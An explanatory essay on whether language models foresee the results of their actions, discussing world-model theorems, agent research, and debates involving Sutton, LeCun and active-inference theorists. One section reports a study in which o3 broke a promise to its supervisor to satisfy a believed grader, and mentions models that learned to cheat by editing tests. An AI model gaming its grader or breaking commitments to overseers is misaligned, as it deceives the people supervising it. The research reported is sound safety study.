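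Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

The advantage replaces the reward, so attempts that did better than average become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the assistant sends ten reminders and ten escalations, and the replies arrive at exactly the expected rates. The average reward is 4.5. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which affects every row equally, the pushes are:

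| Message and result | Number | Reward | Difference from average | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder, reply | 5 | 10 | +5.5 | +27.5 |
| Reminder, no reply | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −22.5 |
| Escalation, reply | 7 | 7 | +2.5 | +17.5 |
| Escalation, no reply | 3 | −3 | −7.5 | −22.5 |

The net push is +5 for reminding and −5 for escalating. After many such rounds, a model that began by copying the office will send reminders almost every time, as the chooser does.

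Yet the whole policy could be a single number, the probability of escalating. Training lowers that number from 0.8 to nearly zero without the model ever predicting a reply. The rewards determined which habit the model acquired, but the habit contains no record of why it was rewarded. Lind's simulated raven learned to prefer the tool in much the same way.

The difference appears when the odds change. If the policy now escalates once in 1,000 messages, it will send 1,000 messages on average before it tries escalating again, and it won't learn much from one attempt. A model that predicts results can switch as soon as it learns the new odds.

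Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works in the training tasks, so it doesn't favour habits over predictions either. A fixed habit would do as well as calculation if every task had the same supplier. But if each task stated different odds and prices, no fixed message would be best in all of them, and a model that worked out the values would get more reward. Many current models reason in writing before they act, so training can also make such calculations more likely when they lead to better results.

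### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

An agent that succeeds at enough different goals can't get by on a few habits. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this claim. They assume the following about the environment and the agent:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change.
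- The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other.
- It accepts goals that consist of up to n steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.
- It doesn't act at random.

The proof uses only the agent's choices between bets, so it doesn't depend on how the agent was trained or on its internal structure. Suppose pressing a lever opens a gate with an unknown probability p. The agent can aim for the gate to open at most r times in ten presses or more than r times, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. An optimal agent chooses the more likely one.

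If p is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. The agent therefore aims for "more than r" when r is six or less and for "at most r" when r is seven or more. An observer who sees it switch at seven can work out, without pressing the lever, that p is between about 0.65 and 0.74. The range would be narrower if the agent had more presses.

An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues show that the estimate of any transition probability P still satisfies

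|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent with δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.7, the error is at most 0.10 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. Even an agent that often fails must contain accurate information if it meets the condition for long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If the true probability is 0.01 and n is 51, the formula allows an error of 0.02, so the agent may contain no information that the event is possible.

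Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in an artificial world of 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the fourth assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities quite well on average. The error fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

The result doesn't hold for agents whose goals must be met on the next step. Someone who only wants a reply at once, and doesn't care about the cost, should escalate whether the chances of getting one are 0.7 with escalation and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.07 and 0.05. An observer can tell from that choice which action is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't put any useful limits on the probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, so the agent may contain a world model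 but doesn't need one.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions, so the agent may act partly at random and may see only part of the state. For agents that act at random, δ must be less than one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets gets at least half of the best possible chance whatever the lever does, so that level of success is no evidence about the lever. Cifuentes also states a version of the theorem for agents that are competent at only some goals of a given length. The original theorem assumes competence at all of them, although Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only a small subset.

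These theorems apply to language models only to the extent that the models meet their conditions. A developer would have to show that a model comes reasonably close to the best possible success rate on goals that take many steps. That is feasible in a small artificial world, but in an office or on the internet nobody can calculate the best possible rate, and the odds don't stay fixed.

### Containing a model and consulting it

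If an agent meets every condition, Richens and colleagues' theorem proves that its policy encodes a world model, but they are clear that it doesn't prove the agent uses one to plan. Suppose an experienced manager writes a sheet of instructions stating which message to send for every supplier and every purpose. Someone who looked up enough cases could work out the odds the manager had in mind. A new employee who follows the sheet sends the same messages as the manager would without predicting anything, even though the sheet contains the information the manager used to forecast.

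To find out whether a system uses its predictions to choose, one has to change a prediction and see whether the choice changes. In WebDreamer, the choice depends on the predictions because the program takes the action with the highest score. When a language model acts without such a program, the prediction may be hidden in its internal activity or written in its reasoning.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that after reinforcement learning on predicting the replies of computer environments, its model predicted replies in its reasoning before acting and used these predictions to reject plans. When fixing a mail server, it predicted that changing the delivery routes would not be enough, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it checks the routes, so it changed the list of recipients instead. Before this training, the model had the order of the two checks backwards and kept trying things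 until it ran out of time.

We would expect this pattern from selection, and the reward was for accurate prediction rather than planning. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always cause what it does next. Researchers could reverse the order of the two checks in the reasoning and see whether the model then changed the routes.

### Changing what a model believes will be rewarded

An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI came closer to the reminder test by changing models' beliefs instead of their reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. It tested whether these versions acted on their beliefs about the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work.

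The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other's described the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so neither copy could simply imitate behavior described in its documents.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

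| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Both copies of the late version had the same history of rewards. If they had only a stored habit of breaking or keeping promises, the two documents should not have made them behave so differently. The late version's choice depended on what it had come to believe about the grader, and this dependence was much weaker earlier in training.

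The same trend appeared with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented EU law. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, behavior changed comparatively little between versions.

Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can earn high rewards consistently without representing reward at all, so this result was not inevitable. Reinforcement learning evidently taught o3 something more flexible than a set of habits, but that may still fall short of foresight. The model could produce the same figures by following a general rule of doing whatever the grader is said to like, without predicting the results of keeping or breaking its promise.

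In one transcript the late version did make such a prediction. It considered sending an honest message, reasoned that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark the work as a failure, and decided to break its promise. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it is evidence that the model can reason this way but not of how often it does. All the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the training on documents might have changed the model in other ways.

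The effect also varies between models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one point of style, this training raised the influence of the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

### What training to act does to prediction

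A model that always sends reminders predicts poorly what an office will do if that office escalates 80% of the time. If the model gives escalation a probability of 0.01, its average loss on the office's records is 5.3 bits per message, compared with 0.72 for a calibrated model. The same probabilities can't both match what people do and always favour the best action, unless people always take the best action.

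Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, measured this effect in Llama 2 and OLMo, two families of open models, by comparing base models with versions trained on human preferences. The trained versions were worse at predicting text in all nine collections tested, which ranged from Wikipedia and scientific papers to conversations with assistants. The decline on conversations is more surprising than the decline on web pages, because the conversations were much like the ones the trained models had learned to take part in.

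This doesn't necessarily mean that the trained models had lost knowledge. A model that always reminds could still know that people usually escalate, and could give the right figure if asked. To check, Li, Shi and colleagues trained both kinds of model further on each collection, and the trained versions still predicted it less well. They conclude only that the lost ability isn't trivial to recover.

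The trained models were better at predicting their own output. When they continued their own text, their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. Their answers also followed a more regular plan. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, and on average the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60% of a trained model's answers. Base models repeated themselves much less, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling to make the overall variety of phrases similar.

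Li, Shi and colleagues argue that some trade-off of this kind may be unavoidable for a model of limited size. A system that pursues a long-term goal has to rely on its own later steps. If each token has a 1% chance of sending a response off course, only about 37% of responses will stay on course for 100 tokens. A model that pursues a goal therefore benefits from reducing its own randomness, while a model of human text has to preserve the randomness in what people write.

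That argument is weaker when the context makes clear which task the model is doing. A large enough model could give different probabilities when continuing a stranger's document than when answering a user. The researchers reply that prompts rarely specify the desired behaviour completely. But their models are several generations old, so the trade-off may be larger or smaller today.

Being able to predict itself helps a model with foresight. In Douglas and colleagues' card game, a model that can't predict its own later moves will misjudge the first one. But predicting its own next words is still passive prediction if the model considers only the words it is going to write. A small classifier that read Llama 2's internal activity predicted the model's words up to three tokens further ahead more accurately for the version given later training than for the base model. This result is no evidence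 that the model had considered any other continuation.

Li, Shi and colleagues suggest using a base model to simulate what might happen and a trained model to decide what to do. One version of WebDreamer is already close to this arrangement. A small general model, trained further to describe the effects of web actions, makes the predictions, and GPT-4o scores them.

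## Does the slogan "LLMs are predictors, so they anticipate" confuse two things?

WebDreamer predicts with one component and chooses with another, so its predictions are easy to distinguish from its choices. People arguing in public about whether language models anticipate have mostly conflated prediction with choice. The best-known case is Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025).

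### What is the next token a prediction of?

Patel suggests that a language model would have to build a world model to emulate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton replies that language models only mimic people, who do have a world model. He says these systems can predict what a person would say but "don't have the ability to predict what will happen."

Patel later asks whether next-token prediction does exactly that, since the model predicts what comes next and then updates on the surprise. Sutton answers that the next token is "what they should say, what the actions should be", not what the world will give them in response. Less than a minute later, Patel proposes next-token prediction as the model's goal. Sutton rejects this because a goal has to involve changing something outside the system. He says that tokens "come at you" and that predicting them doesn't influence them.

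In one answer the token is the model's own action, which is true when the model is in use and its tokens become its output. In the other the token arrives from outside, which is true during pretraining, when the tokens come from a fixed text. Sutton is right on the central point that, in both phases, predicting the next token is different from predicting how the world would respond to each thing the model might say.

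But Sutton goes too far when he also says that a model in conversation has no prediction of how the other person will respond. A model pretrained on dialogues learns to predict both speakers. If a shop assistant in a transcript writes "We've sold out of the blue ones," a good base model will give a fairly high probability to a customer's reply that begins with "When". It would give different probabilities if the assistant had written "That will be £400". The model therefore predicts the reply, and its prediction depends on the remark. This prediction may be a poor guide when the remark is the model's own, for the reasons that the box with the prize illustrates, but it is still a prediction of what someone will do next.

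A chatbot program stops generating at the end of the assistant's turn, so nobody sees what the model would have predicted for the user's next turn. That may make it easy to think no such prediction exists.

### Having a prediction, using it and learning from it

Patel replies that one can ask a model what a user might say. Sutton accepts that it would answer well, but says it has no prediction "in the substantive sense", because nothing that happens will surprise it, and it won't change if the user says something unexpected. Patel objects that models do change course within a conversation. For example, a model working on a mathematics problem may write that its approach is wrong and try another.

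Three different claims are in play here:

- **Having a prediction:** the system gives some outcomes a higher probability than others.
- **Using it unprompted:** the prediction affects what the system does without anyone asking for it.
- **Learning from its failure:** when the prediction turns out wrong, the system changes in a way that lasts.

Asking a model what a user will say shows only that it has a prediction, or can produce one. Someone who has just told a tactless joke may be able to say, if asked, exactly how the listener was going to take it, even though they didn't use that knowledge when they decided to tell it.

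Patel's mathematics example concerns use, but the model is correcting its own reasoning, and nothing outside has contradicted a prediction. An agent that runs a command and gets an unexpected reply is a better example. *Qwen-AgentWorld* examined a model's reasoning on terminal tasks, found the turns in which it predicted what the computer would do next, and compared these predictions with what happened. Reinforcement learning on predicting environments raised the share that were right from 69.9% to 78.3%. The model wrote these predictions while working on the tasks, so some language models do predict results without a separate request. However, the figures cover only turns that contained an explicit prediction, so they don't show how often the model made predictions or whether it acted on them.

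Sutton's main concern is lasting change. But a person with severe amnesia, who forgets each conversation within minutes, can still expect a certain answer, be surprised by a different one and choose their next words accordingly. It would be strange to say they made no prediction just because the same answer will surprise them again tomorrow.

Nor is learning from failure enough for foresight. Pretraining keeps adjusting the weights in response to errors on trillions of tokens, and what it trains is still passive prediction. The surprise test therefore sorts systems differently from the four conditions for foresight:

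| System | Has predictions | Chooses its actions by them | Learns lastingly from their failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model during pretraining | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chess program that searches with fixed weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assistant asked how a user will reply | Yes | Not shown | No |

The chess program will lose the same way tomorrow if its opponent repeats today's moves. But it still compares the outcomes of its possible moves and plays the best one, which a pretraining run doesn't do.

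Developers can also have a model predict before it acts and then learn from its errors. Li, Ran and colleagues did this with WMLLM, the molecule-designing system, by letting its prediction error contribute directly to the training signal. WMLLM learns only while training continues, but it is a language model that changes because something unexpected happened, so Sutton's complaint is more about how companies usually deploy language models than about what such models can be.

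### What Sutton and LeCun say in 2026

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who have since founded the company Oak Lab, explain their case in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026). When the interviewer mentions that assistants remember things about their users, Sutton answers, "Their weights never change." Javed says more carefully that new context changes the model's state, and that the model has already learned how to respond to different states but learns nothing further.

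They argue for continual learning on the grounds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. Every agent's model of the world is therefore a rough approximation, which the agent has to keep adjusting to its current surroundings. Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk, but over two or three years learn to walk again by watching their feet. On this view, a language model with fixed weights couldn't adjust in that way, however much extra context it was given.

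The obstacle is technical. Updating a whole network on one new example damages much of what the network already knew. Javed says that Cursor, a coding tool, avoids this damage by updating some of its models on data pooled from many users. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learned rate of change, so that most weights would barely move.

This argument strongly supports learning after deployment, but it does little to show that a system that doesn't learn lacks foresight. Someone who returns to their home town after 20 years may plan a route through a street that has since closed. Their model of the town is out of date, and updating it would help, but they still compared routes by where each would lead.

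Another of Sutton's claims in the same interview bears more directly on foresight. He says AI has no instances of a system learning a model and then planning with it, though he immediately adds that there may be a counterexample. There are several, including the robots that Assran and colleagues built on V-JEPA 2, which chose their movements with a learned model. Javed narrows the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovered for itself, such as the private vocabulary that athletes develop for their own movements. That version is harder to refute, but a system that can't discover its own abstractions could still choose actions by their predicted results.

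Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, made a simpler complaint in a lecture at Brown University in April. He said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might be dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and "an action that you imagine taking" and predicts the next state, which makes its predictions action-conditional. LeCun ran AI research at Meta for 12 years (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026) and left to found AMI Labs, which builds world models.

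LeCun's lecture slides, *World Models* (2026), contrast two ways of building an agent. In "action prediction", the system goes straight from the situation to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". In planning, it uses a world model to search for actions that accomplish the task. The slides put LLM-based agents in the first group. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun said he didn't understand how people could even think of building agents that can't predict consequences before they act.

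"Action prediction" is a fair description of what imitation rewards, which corresponds to P(a | h), the factor of a transcript's probability that concerns what people do next. But it doesn't describe every agent built on a language model. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), a game-playing agent gives a language model the current state, one possible action and its current understanding of the rules. The model reasons about them and writes a prediction of the next state and reward. The agent repeats this for each possible action and evaluates the results. This is LeCun's second design with a language model in place of the world model. LeCun also holds that a world model should predict an abstract summary of the outcome instead of every detail, and a sentence such as "the door opens" is such a summary.

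Whether such predictions are accurate enough is a separate question that depends on the environment. Language models have done well at predicting household chores simulated in text and badly at predicting the contents of a particular shop. LeCun's argument is strongest for the physical world. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), reports that he told an audience in Seoul in October that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. But he said that no robot can yet do a task without any training for it, while a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

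One of LeCun's favourite arguments doesn't support his point about actions. The slides estimate that a large language model trains on about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and in that time 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about a byte per second, deliver about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The comparison suggests that text leaves out a great deal, but it counts only what reaches the child's eyes, not what the child does. A child who sat still and watched a screen for four years would receive just as many bytes.

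### Brains that model their own effects

Neuroscientists and philosophers have made a version of the argument that centers on action. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) start from a similarity between brains and generative AI, since many theories treat the brain as a system that predicts its own sensory input. But a living thing has to "capture and control the sensory consequences of action" to survive, whereas generative AI learns its models passively. They argue that intervening in the world tests an organism's model, and that genuine understanding depends on this.

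In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (Clark, 2024), the philosopher Andy Clark, one of the paper's co-authors, notes that he usually sees his cat and his furniture together, though neither causes the other to appear. Treading on the cat's tail, however, causes wailing and sometimes a scratch. A creature that acts has to distinguish causes from things that merely occur together. A language model gets only a "verbal fossil trail" of people's actions, such as sentences about treading on tails and what happened next. Clark compares it to someone who has a library of every past experiment but can't run a new one.

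Research gives some support to the idea that prediction and action are closely connected in the brain. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) cites recordings from mice in which upcoming actions influenced almost all areas of the neocortex, including those usually called sensory. It proposes that each area of the cortex computes two things, each feeding into the other: the next sensory state given the present state and an action, and an action suited to the task. These correspond to the two factors of the transcript, a world model and a policy. The paper concedes that language models arguably already learn in a similar way, because methods such as ReAct put actions into their reasoning.

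In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) reply to Pezzulo's group that the passivity of language models is mostly a matter of degree. A model's outputs change the world when people publish them, carry out the plans in them, feed them to other software or pick up ideas from them. Every token written to a user is a small action. In 2023 the models lacked feedback, because companies trained a new generation only about once a year and little of what a model had caused fed back into training. Kulveit and colleagues expected feedback to become faster and more extensive as developers trained models on conversations with users or updated them continuously.

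They illustrate why feedback matters with a person who sees the world only through a bank of security-camera feeds. Knowing their own hair colour would help this person find themselves on the screens, but waving a hand and seeing which figure moves would be a very effective way to do it.

Kulveit and colleagues are right that outputs are actions, but an action can have effects that the actor doesn't predict. That a model's words affect the world therefore doesn't bear on whether the model foresees those effects, unless the effects reach the model in some form it can learn from or respond to. They also predict that models given this feedback would change the world to match their predictions. Research on consequence-blindness shows that this depends on whether the training method rewards a model for such changes, and ordinary gradient steps may not.

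Clark wrote in 2024 that text-predicting AIs had no practical ability to intervene on the world. Kulveit's side has gained support since then, because an agent in a terminal can now type a command, read the result a moment later, and so run its own experiment. Clark had allowed for this, writing that AIs that launched responses and observed the effects would come closer to the grip that active beings have on their worlds.

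In *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025), three members of the original group discuss future robots and agents. They still describe current training as almost exclusively passive, but they allow that "agency may be unnecessary" if the data are large and varied enough to include every relevant contingency. They worry that a system that learns only from human data can't exceed what people know and express. They also think a system can learn interactively without a body. A digital sports coach, for example, could learn which advice works by giving it and watching how the athletes perform.

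Both groups agree that a system can learn something about consequences from records of other people's actions and something more from acting, but they disagree about how much more. Lampinen and colleagues' passive learner picked up a strategy for experimenting from records of an expert, which suggests that a system can learn more from reading than Clark's library comparison implies. The 62 hours of robot data behind V-JEPA 2 suggest that a little acting may add a lot.

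### Acting to make a prediction come true

Both groups work with active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The theory might seem to remove the distinction between predicting and choosing.

According to the theory, perception and action both reduce the mismatch between the sensations the brain predicts and those it receives. If someone's skin is colder than predicted, the brain can revise the prediction, or the person can put on a coat. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) explains movement in the same way. The brain predicts the sensations a movement would produce, and reflexes contract the muscles so that those sensations occur. On this account, acting means making a prediction come true, so the theory needs no separate idea of goals or rewards. Someone might therefore argue that a system that predicts well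 already has most of what an agent needs.

But the predictions that drive action in active inference resemble a railway timetable, not a forecast. If a train comes at 10:30, an entry of "10:15" is wrong in the station's log of arrivals, but in the timetable it means the train is late. Kenny points out that past text and the statistics of language drive a language model's predictions, while an organism's predictions also have to fit the sensations it has when its body is in its normal state. A lost hiker at nightfall would forecast getting colder, but according to the theory, the hiker's brain predicts warmth, which is why the hiker looks for shelter.

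The hiker still has to find out which action will bring warmth. In a simplified form, the theory gives each action a score:

expected surprise of a = − sum over outcomes of P(o | s, do(a)) × log p\*(o)

p\*(o) is the probability of outcome o according to the "timetable". Suppose p\* is 0.9 for being warm and 0.1 for being cold. The hiker has an 80% chance of being warm if they find a hut and a 20% chance if they stay put. With logarithms to base 2, the expected surprise is 0.79 bits for the hut and 2.69 bits for staying put, so the hiker heads for the hut.

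This is the same calculation as the assistant's choice between a reminder and an escalation, with log p\*(o) in place of the value U(o). It still requires a separate prediction for each action and a comparison between them. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes agents that also favour actions likely to reduce their uncertainty, and it couples inference with "policy selection". Kenny's version of the theory uses a different measure and treats the action under way as part of the state, so the model can be written without mentioning actions. But each action still has its own table of what tends to follow it. *Active Inference* (2026) describes such models as "combining beliefs and preferences to drive action selection".

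Active inference therefore still distinguishes forecasting from wanting, but as two kinds of prediction, P and p\*. Choosing becomes a comparison of scores.

A base model that writes text makes its predictions come true, since a program will probably write the word to which the model gives a high probability. But its p\* and P are the same. If lost hikers in stories usually sit down and give up, the model will usually write that the hiker in its own story does too. To be an agent in Friston's sense, it would need to have a p\* that differs from what normally happens and to compare ways of bringing it about. Reinforcement learning could supply such a p\*, because rewards favour some outcomes over others, but it may or may not make the model compare ways of reaching them.

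### Predicting people who plan

The best argument for the slogan is that people write a great deal of text while carrying out plans, so a model that predicts this text very well must work out what the writers were trying to do and how they expected to do it. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of the brain.

Suppose someone is selling a bicycle by email and hopes to get £300. The seller expects a buyer to offer £320 if the asking price is £400, but only £250 if it is £320, and so asks for £400. A model that uses only the typical price of such bicycles might give "400" a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 2.3 bits. One that infers the seller's reasoning might give it 0.8, for a loss of 0.3 bits. To make the better prediction, the model may have to predict the buyer's reply to each price and identify which price the seller would prefer given those replies. These steps are the third and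 fourth conditions for foresight, and a model that takes them does so only to predict a number.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a view that fits this picture, in which language models simulate the processes that produce text. This view also weakens Sutton's objection that a language model merely mimics people who have a model of the world, because mimicking them closely enough may require having much of their model.

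The usual answer distinguishes the predictor from the character it predicts. In the example, the seller wants £300 and chooses the price for that reason. The predictor would do just as well predicting a seller who hates haggling and sells the bicycle for £250. To work out which house a burglar will choose next, a detective has to compare the dogs, alarms and ways out at each house as the burglar would, but the detective isn't choosing a house to burgle. In the same way, a model can represent a choice between actions without making one. Pretraining is also consequence-blind, so it doesn't reward the model for how the sale turns out.

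Good prediction also requires less than the argument implies. If most sellers ask for a third more than they hope to get, a model that had learned this rule could predict £400 without considering the buyer. The networks that failed on the star-shaped graph show how readily training produces a shortcut when one is available. Training a model to predict planners therefore rewards it for working through their plans only where simpler patterns don't predict well enough.

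Even so, much of the argument still holds when we distinguish the predictor from the character. A model that can reproduce the seller's reasoning can compare actions by their results, and a user can prompt it to do so. Suppose the model arrives at the price of £400 by comparing the replies that different prices would get, and a program then emails that price to a real buyer. The system as a whole has chosen an action because of its predicted results, whoever we say the foresight belongs to. Similarly, a person who asks themselves what their shrewd aunt would do, and does it, acts with foresight even if they reason entirely in her style.

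So the answer depends more on whose goals are involved than on whether there is any foresight. With a different prompt, the same network may play a careless seller who lacks foresight. A character also can't know more than the network does, so a model that writes as confidently as a well-informed seller may make the same mistake as the imitator with the two boxes.

Later training makes the distinction between a model and the characters it produces less useful in practice. It gives the model one usual character, the assistant, which appears in nearly every conversation, and uses rewards to shape that character's choices. OpenAI's o3 acted on what it had come to believe about its grader, and this would be hardly less worrying if only the character was doing so.

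### The slogan as a numbered argument

Written out in full, the slogan becomes an argument in five steps:

1. Pretraining makes a language model good at predicting what comes next in a text.
2. A system that predicts what comes next, and acts on its predictions, anticipates.
3. So a language model that writes text anticipates.
4. A system that anticipates works out what its possible actions would lead to, and chooses between them on that basis.
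5. So a language model that writes text works out what its possible actions would lead to, and chooses between them on that basis.

The meaning of "anticipate" changes at step 4, and no single meaning makes both step 2 and step 4 true. The first three steps are sound in the listener's sense, in which someone at dinner anticipates the word "salt". A model's predictions affect what it does when it generates text, because they determine what it is likely to write. But step 4 is false in this sense, because the listener isn't choosing between actions. Step 4 is true in the speaker's sense, in which someone imagines the replies to two remarks before making one. Step 2 is false in that sense, because Pavlov's dogs predicted food and responded to the prediction without considering what else they might do.

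The opposite slogan, that language models only predict text and so can't foresee anything, has a similar fault, because it infers what a trained system can do from what pretraining rewards. Pretraining rewards only text prediction, but the trained system may be able to predict the results of actions described in text, and later training may extend what it can do. Sutton makes the same inference when he says that a system that mimics what people say can't predict what will happen.

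A weaker argument does work:

1. Pretraining makes a language model good at predicting what comes next in a text.
2. When the model writes, its predictions affect what it writes.
3. Some of its training text records what followed from people's actions, and some of it comes from people who were choosing what to do.
4. So a language model that writes text anticipates in the broad sense, and pretraining rewards it for learning something about what actions lead to and how people choose between them.
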